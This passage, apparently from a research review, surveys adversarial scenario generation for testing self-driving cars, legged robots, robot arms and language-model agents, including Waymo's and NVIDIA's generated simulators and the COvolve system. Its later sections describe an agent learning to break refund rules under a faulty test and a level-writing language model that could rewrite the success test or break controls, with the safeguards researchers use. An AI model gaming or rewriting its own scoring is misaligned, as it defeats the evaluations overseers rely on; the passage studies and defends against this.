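Developers now also create rare scenarios with world models that generate what a car's sensors would record. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the traffic, or change the car's route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture, and a vehicle going the wrong way.

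Waymo says that these simulations create a more rigorous safety benchmark. Its announcement gives no figures for how often its cars fail in the generated scenes, or for how well their behaviour there matches their behaviour on real roads. The world model lets Waymo test more scenes, but the company still has to search them. The announcement describes engineers choosing the scenes, and doesn't mention an adversary that selects them based on the car's performance.

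*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar system, NVIDIA's generated simulator, with an older simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings. Four driving policies drove through the same 501 scenes in both simulators, for 20 seconds each. The policies' ranking by total collisions and departures from the road was the same in both.

The researchers take this as direct evidence that their simulator is "a faithful proxy of the real world". There are several reasons for doubt:

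- Three of the four policies were the same model with four, two and one cameras. They came out in that order, which almost anyone would have predicted.
- The comparison was with another simulator. The researchers argue that the older one is close to reality near the recorded route, and they counted incidents only within four metres of it. That excludes many of the unusual situations for which a generated simulator is most useful.
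- OmniDreams generates video in short chunks, so the policies could choose a new course only every 0.53 seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about seven metres in that time, which matters in an emergency.

When cars strayed further from the recorded route, the older simulator's images deteriorated sharply, while OmniDreams's stayed much closer to real video. This makes OmniDreams more useful for testing unusual manoeuvres. But realistic images don't guarantee that other vehicles move realistically, or that a crash in the simulator would also happen on the road.

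Scoring can also fail. OmniDreams generates its images from a map that records the position of each vehicle and pedestrian. A developer can add something unusual, such as an animal, by editing it into the first image, and a special version of the model then predicts how it moves. The animal is not on the map, so a scoring program that uses the map to detect collisions will not register one if the car hits the animal.

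### Making a walking robot fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was simple and couldn't see the terrain. The other was among the most robust available, and a team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition.

The adversary is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. At each step it observes the robot and chooses a disturbance, which can be a change in the speed command, an error in the robot's estimate of its own tilt, or a push. Like Pinto and colleagues' adversary, it acts during the episode rather than choosing a level in advance. The errors in the tilt estimate are attacks on the robot's observations, so the study is only partly about changes to the environment.

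The researchers rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall or hit its body on something, rather than simply for lowering the controller's reward. The controller's reward depends mostly on how accurately the robot follows its speed command, so an adversary could lower it by making the robot walk slightly too slowly. Extra rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its joints helped the adversary learn before it had caused its first fall.

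The researchers used their knowledge of real robots to limit the adversary's disturbances. A force of 10,000 newtons would knock over any 50-kilogram robot, so testing it would reveal nothing useful. They kept changes to the speed command within 0.5 metres per second, and left out errors in the joint sensors because modern ones make hardly any. They also penalised abrupt changes, because without the penalty the adversary switched its disturbances from one extreme to the other, which real sensor errors don't do.

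A series of small disturbances could make even the competition controller fall on flat ground. Shi and colleagues also tried the attacks on the real robot, though without the pushes, which they could control only in simulation. The limits on the disturbances make them realistic, but don't guarantee that a better controller could have stayed upright.

### Retraining the robot and attacking again

A small experiment with the simple controller illustrates the search-and-retrain loop. The simulated robot walked forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground, and the adversary could push its body with up to 100 newtons in each direction.

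In the first round, the researchers let the adversary push the robot from only one side, and it learned to make the robot fall. They retrained the controller against these pushes, then trained a new adversary that could push from either side. The new adversary also made the robot fall, mainly by pushing from the side that the first one couldn't use.

The researchers created this gap on purpose, so the result shows that a new search can find a weakness that retraining left alone, but not how often such weaknesses remain after an unrestricted search. They report that retraining on the attacks notably improved robustness, but warn that with too many attacks, a controller keeps falling over in training and can become overcautious. They therefore exposed only some of the simulated robots to the adversary and trained the rest with ordinary domain randomization.

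### Changing the shape of an object

One of the most important environment settings for a robot arm is the shape of the object it handles. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for small changes in shape that make a trained policy fail. The tasks were picking up household objects, plugging in connectors and opening drawers.

The computer represents each object as a mesh of triangles. The search works as follows:

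1. Choose a few points on the surface to move and others to hold still. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, suggests points that are likely to cause failures while leaving the object plausible.
2. Move the chosen points by random amounts, and bend the rest of the surface smoothly to fit.
3. Run the policy on each new shape in simulation, with the object in many different starting positions.
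4. Keep the shapes with the lowest success rates, change a random subset of their points, and repeat.

The last step changes only some of the points so that it doesn't undo what already works. One version of the method also limits the average distance the points can move, which keeps the new shape close to the original.

The researchers then tested some of these shapes on a real arm. Success fell from 90% on the original object to as low as 22.5% on a changed one. Retraining the policy on a particular shape raised success on the real version of that shape to as much as 90%. They report that the real results closely matched the simulated ones, which makes this the most direct evidence among these studies that failures found in simulation also occur in reality. The figures are the most extreme results, though, so the typical effect was smaller.

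In simulation, retraining the policy on a changed shape raised its success on that shape by up to 60 percentage points, without making it worse on the original object. Goel and colleagues retrained on one shape at a time, so their results show that retraining can fix a known failure, but not that the policy can then handle other changed shapes.

A deformed shape is a fair test only if the task can still be done with it. A slightly bent plug might still fit its socket with a better technique, but a badly bent one will never fit. The rules for bending the mesh keep the object in one piece, and the vision-language model checks whether it still looks plausible, but neither shows that the task is possible. Retraining shows this if the policy reaches 90% success on the shape. If retraining fails, the task may be impossible, or the policy may just not have learned it.

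The vision-language model was also unreliable for some industrial parts, such as USB connectors, probably because it had seen few of them in training. A person could choose the points for those parts by hand. A check that relies on another trained model can fail on unusual objects, where a developer most needs it.

### What counts as a level for a language-model agent

A language-model agent works by writing text and using software tools, for example to search a database or run code. For such an agent, a level consists of the task, files, tools and any simulated users that define one episode. In a customer-service level, the task might be to handle a refund request. The files would hold the order records and the company's refund rules, the tools would let the agent look up orders and issue refunds, and a second language model would play the customer. An adversary could corrupt a record, make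 a tool return errors, or have the customer forget the order number.

Any of these changes can make the task impossible or change the right answer. The agent can't process the refund if the adversary deletes the order, and it should refuse if the adversary moves the purchase date past the refund deadline. If the test still rewards issuing the refund, the agent would learn to break the rules. As with the mouse and the wrongly rewarded corner, an adversary that maximises regret would favour this faulty level. A faulty reward is also much harder to spot among files and conversations than in a maze.

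A path search cannot determine whether such a task is solvable, because the agent can write anything. One substitute is to store a worked solution with each level and run it to check that it passes the test. This proves that a solution exists, but the test may still reject other good answers or accept bad ones. A second agent's success, as in PAIRED, is also evidence that the task is solvable, unless that agent exploited a fault in the test.

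He, Chen and colleagues found that varying the levels also helps language-model agents. But they didn't use an adversary, so their experiment doesn't show whether choosing levels based on the agent's weaknesses would help further.

### When a language model writes the levels

COvolve, the system in which a language model writes both levels and policies, gives indirect evidence about language-model agents. The language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes a Python program that acts in the environment instead of acting there itself. The results therefore show how well a language model can serve as an adversary and a programmer, but give less evidence about how adversarial training would affect a language-model agent.

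Sygkounas and colleagues tested the finished policies on four environments the system hadn't generated. Three were standard grid mazes, some with locked doors, and the fourth was a new town in the driving simulator CARLA. They compared three ways of choosing a policy for each episode. One always used the latest policy, one picked at random from all the policies so far, and COvolve picked from a mixture weighted to do well on its hardest level. The table shows average returns on a scale from 0 to 1, over two runs of the whole system.

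| Test environment | Latest policy | Random choice | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a key and a door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| New town in CARLA | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

In the mazes, the mixture did no better than the latest policy. It did somewhat better in the new town, but there were only two runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The mixture helped most on COvolve's own earlier levels, some of which the latest policy could no longer solve.

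The perfect scores in the mazes are less impressive than they look. The test mazes had at most one locked door, while COvolve's generated levels often had several that the agent had to open in order. MiniGrid, the software behind the mazes, is also public, so GPT-5.2 may have seen programs that solve them. The comparison doesn't include policies written for random levels either, so we can't tell whether the adversary was responsible for the good results.

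Another experiment shows that the gradual increase in difficulty mattered. When the researchers asked the model to write a policy directly for the hardest level, it consistently failed, even with several attempts to improve the policy. Policies developed through the easier levels did much better. This agrees with evidence from four-legged robots that much of the benefit of adversarial training comes from including easier levels.

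### Keeping the adversary away from the scoring

A language model that writes levels as code can lower the agent's score in ways that an adversary that only moves walls can't. It could break the controls, hide the goal, or rewrite the test for success so that no agent can pass. Sygkounas and colleagues instruct the model to minimise the score, so they have to block each of these methods separately.

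In the obstacle-navigation task, the function that decides whether the agent has reached the goal is outside the code that the model writes, and the instructions forbid the model to change it. The program also checks that there is a route wide enough for the agent. In the mazes, the generated code must call a search that confirms the maze can be solved, and it can try up to 1,000 layouts before giving up.

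The driving levels have weaker protection against being impossible. The instructions tell the model to keep at least one safe way of driving and forbid it to create unavoidable collisions. They also rule out buses and trucks, which might block the road, and allow only one change to the code at a time. But these instructions don't guarantee that a level is passable, and no search confirms that a careful driver could get through the traffic. If a policy crashes on a new driving level, someone still has to work out whether the policy or the level is at fault.
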